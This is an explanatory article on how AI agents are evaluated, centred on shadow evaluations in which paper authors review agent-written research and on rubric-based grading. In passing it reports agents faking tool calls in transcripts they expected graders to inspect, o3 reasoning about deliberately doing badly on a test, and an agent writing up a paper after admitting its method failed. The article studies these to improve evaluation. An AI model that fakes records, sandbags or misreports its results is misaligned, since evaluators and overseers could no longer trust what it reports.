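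People also disagree about which tasks are flawed. A team at Amazon had separately checked the 50 τ-bench airline tasks and flagged 24, while Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, but each flagged some that the other considered sound. If each had flagged half the tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 25. Their agreement is well above chance, but they still disagreed on nearly a fifth of the tasks.

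People reading a transcript can also disagree about whether an action is cheating. In the cybersecurity study, agents in the runs with no instruction had a search tool and no rule against looking up solutions. Real attackers look things up, so a successful search could count as a relevant skill. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where there may be no published solution. A transcript can show that the agent searched, but whether the search spoils the result depends on whether the benchmark's designers want to measure finding known attacks or devising new ones.

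A transcript may itself be false. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of agents that expected the grader to inspect their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Researchers who rely on transcripts therefore need a system outside the agent's control to record its actions.

Even an accurate and complete record may not show why an agent acted as it did. The written reasoning sometimes helps. OpenAI's o3, for example, reasoned about deliberately doing badly on a test before it answered honestly, and its score would not have revealed this. But a model's stated reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. If an agent reads a published solution and then submits the right flag, the transcript also does not show whether it could have found the flag alone.

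Answering that requires another run without the solution, or at least a comparison between groups of runs, like the one between the three sets of instructions. The Phoenix group likewise had to change the fireboss's thinking speed, as well as record its workload, to find out what slowed it down. Kirgis and colleagues advise researchers to first count how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs, and to make causal claims only when an experiment supports them. For example, if agents that write their own tests pass more often, the tests may be helping, or better agents may simply be more likely to write tests.

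## Agents' research papers judged by people who know the problem

Open-ended research is hard to benchmark because nobody can say in advance exactly what a good answer looks like. Researchers have to choose which hypotheses to try, decide what evidence would settle the question, and recognise when to start again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors review what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their paper.

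### Why they did not use a benchmark or blind review

In most tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a number, such as a small language model's score on a set of questions. A program can check the result, which makes these tests objective, cheap and easy to repeat. Agents have beaten human experts on some of them, including one where the task was to make a small model train faster. But these tests only cover research whose success can be measured with a metric chosen in advance.

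The other common method is to submit agents' papers to a conference, where the reviewers do not know who wrote them. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Its developers entered three of its papers in a workshop. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold according to Sakana AI, the company behind the system. The developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

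Kirgis and colleagues consider blind review too noisy for this purpose. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Agents can also produce papers cheaply, so a developer could submit many and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of twenty gets in is

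1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

Pass@20 counts a success if any one of 20 papers passes, so it shows little about how good a typical paper is. The AI Scientist's developers disclosed all three of their submissions, so this objection applies less to them.

Researchers who have written a paper but not yet published it have spent months on its question and can check an answer in detail. The agent cannot find their results online or reproduce them from its training data.

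### Six days and $3,000 for each question

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which they call the Personas paper, is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, the TabPFN paper, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not in response to harmless changes, and that takes advantage of how these particular models work.

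The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, further credits for running experiments, and access to the web. It could create subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it, and it could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

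People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable.

### Good engineering and two rejections

The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the study's collaborators. Before seeing any results, nearly all of them had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix.

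The authors still rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. They also found a few minor results interesting. In the Personas run, for example, the agent trained a model to write in the style of a misaligned model, and the model did not start behaving badly in other ways. But neither paper made much progress on its question. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had hand-picked the five traits it studied.

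Kirgis and colleagues then read the transcripts and identified five failure modes.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what publishable research requires | The agents dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
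| Ineffective backtracking | Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent |
| Instruction drift | The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5, and both papers exceeded the page limit |

The agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it warned them of many of the faults that the researchers later found. But it listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents treated them as about equally important. The researchers could not tell how good these AI reviews were, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected both papers.

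### What a pass/fail grader would have missed

The TabPFN run is the clearest case of an agent failing to backtrack. The agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper on this negative result, arguing that looking inside the model offers no advantage. It also proposed a general-purpose alarm that uses only the model's predictions.

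Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, reviewed the agent's version. Nobody ran an automatic grader on it, but two plausible checks show what one might have recorded.

| Possible check | Likely verdict | What Nguyen saw |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's alarm beat two published ones on artificial data? | Pass | The alarm closely resembled earlier methods and did much worse on real data |
| Does an alarm that uses the model's inner workings beat general ones? | Fail | A few failed attempts do not prove that no such alarm can work |

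The agent would have earned credit on the first check for something the question did not ask for. The alarm's score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent had also written its own version of one of the published alarms, although the original code was available, so even the result that passed might have failed in a fair comparison.

The second check would have correctly failed the paper without showing why. In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent tried do not work, so the experiments had probably reached a correct result. The agent's mistake was the "huge leap" from those few signals to all possible ones, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. A fail alone would not distinguish this agent from one that found no result, or show its developers that it needed to keep looking.

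### A second model and scaffold

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It did find a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes.

It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused and little money for writing the paper. The first two agents had spent too little, but Kirgis and colleagues count both as the same failure mode. A failure mode that includes both overspending and underspending is easy to reproduce, so the repetition is better evidence of weak experiments than of a specific problem with budgets.

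Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, thinks the scaffold had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive one would easily fix some of the problems, according to a *Nature* news story translated in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). After the pilot runs, the team had asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold, with limited success. People might still design a better one, and most of the collaborators had said before the study that a failure might be due to the scaffold.

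### How far to trust the authors' verdicts

Two papers are a very small sample, and both concern empirical AI research. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written them, and they already had their own answers. In 1988, Cohen and Howe worried that experts would judge a program too generously, but here the experts might have been too harsh. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas derived from their papers and favoured those that resembled their own. Africa's notes show how this could happen. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that Africa would have left out of a real review.

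The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclosed this and surveyed collaborators who hold other views. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, since anyone can see that a paper is too long or that its data are artificial, and AI reviewers who saw only the papers made many of the same criticisms. Bias could have affected the exact scores, or the decision to describe the problem as a lack of creativity. Some co-authors disagree with that description and think the agents instead stuck to a belief they formed early.

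The study also had no human control, whereas METR's review of agents' code included human-written changes. A comparable control would be a paper by a skilled researcher given six days to answer the same question. The original authors had months, so their paper can't serve as this control.

### Whether expert judgment can be rerun

People who prefer automatic scoring object that other laboratories cannot reproduce an expert's judgment, such as Nguyen's, whereas anyone with Tileworld can repeat Pollack's trials with a new agent. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reviews take days, and the team spent more than a hundred hours reading transcripts. Questions also become less useful as tests once their answers are published. The Personas paper is now public, so an agent with web access could look up its results. Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain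 an agentic evaluation*, argue that private methods and data make an evaluation harder to scrutinise or build on. The team released the reviews but withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper was still unpublished.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried to make expert judgment repeatable. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to existing papers and stated what each would have to achieve. An AI model drafted detailed rubrics from their answers, and the scientists corrected the drafts. A language model then graded each agent's paper, code and logs against the rubric four times. The grader gives reasons and cites evidence for each verdict so that other people can check its work (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026).

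Nine agents produced 135 papers, and none met every condition. This is a strict test, because one missing file is enough to fail a paper. If a rubric had 20 independent conditions and an agent met each with probability 0.84, it would meet all of them only 3% of the time. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 papers. Scientific targets were missed in 83 papers, and the other 52 failed for different reasons, so the overall result does not mean that every study failed scientifically.

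The rubric makes the grading repeatable, but not necessarily correct. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, and it may give higher scores to work in its own style. Evans found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with experts about the quality of ideas. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), one AI reviewer gave a paper 6 out of 10 and asked for minor revisions, while another gave it 4 and considered rejecting it. A rubric's narrower questions should be easier to answer consistently, but the scientists must write them before seeing the papers and may not anticipate a mistake like the one Nguyen found.

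Kirgis and colleagues see shadow evaluations as complementary to automatic tests. A sensible approach would be to use experts to find out how agents fail, then write repeatable checks for those failures.

### Newer models and results in mathematics

*Into the Unknown* also gives some idea of how quickly the shadow evaluations are going out of date. The table compares the two models from those evaluations with two newer ones. Integrity conditions include whether the reported numbers match the logs, and research conditions cover what the study had to deliver and achieve.

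| Model | Integrity conditions met | Research conditions met | Papers meeting every integrity condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |

A paper can fail an integrity condition through carelessness, so the low integrity score for Claude Opus 4.8 does not necessarily conflict with the shadow evaluations, which found no significant attempt to deceive. For example, Nguyen noticed that the main text and appendix of the TabPFN agent's paper described two different alarms, so at least one description was probably wrong.

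The newer models score much higher, but some old problems remain. Lee and colleagues read 64 transcripts from the nine agents and found insufficient backtracking in 34. In one transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed the target, then wrote the paper anyway. Agents' longer runs were no better than their shorter ones, which fits Kirgis and colleagues' view that more time would not have saved their two papers.

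Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Agents could choose any method, and the test measured the result, which avoids the problem of biased reviewers. The best attempt by recent models achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test has used only one paper so far. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with more papers and newer models. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

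AI can already solve some open problems in mathematics, with research of the highest standard. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Finding the proof required choosing an approach that nobody had made work before.

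The mathematicians' question had a precise test of success, while the Personas agent had to decide for itself what counted as a good account of personality. Lean also definitively checks whether a proof works, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge which of the many criticisms they received mattered. A correct proof remains correct however many attempts failed before it, so selective reporting does not weaken it the way it weakens a conference acceptance.

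The difference in results may therefore come from how easily an answer can be checked, but the models also differed. Running a shadow evaluation with the models that proved the conjecture would help separate the two explanations.
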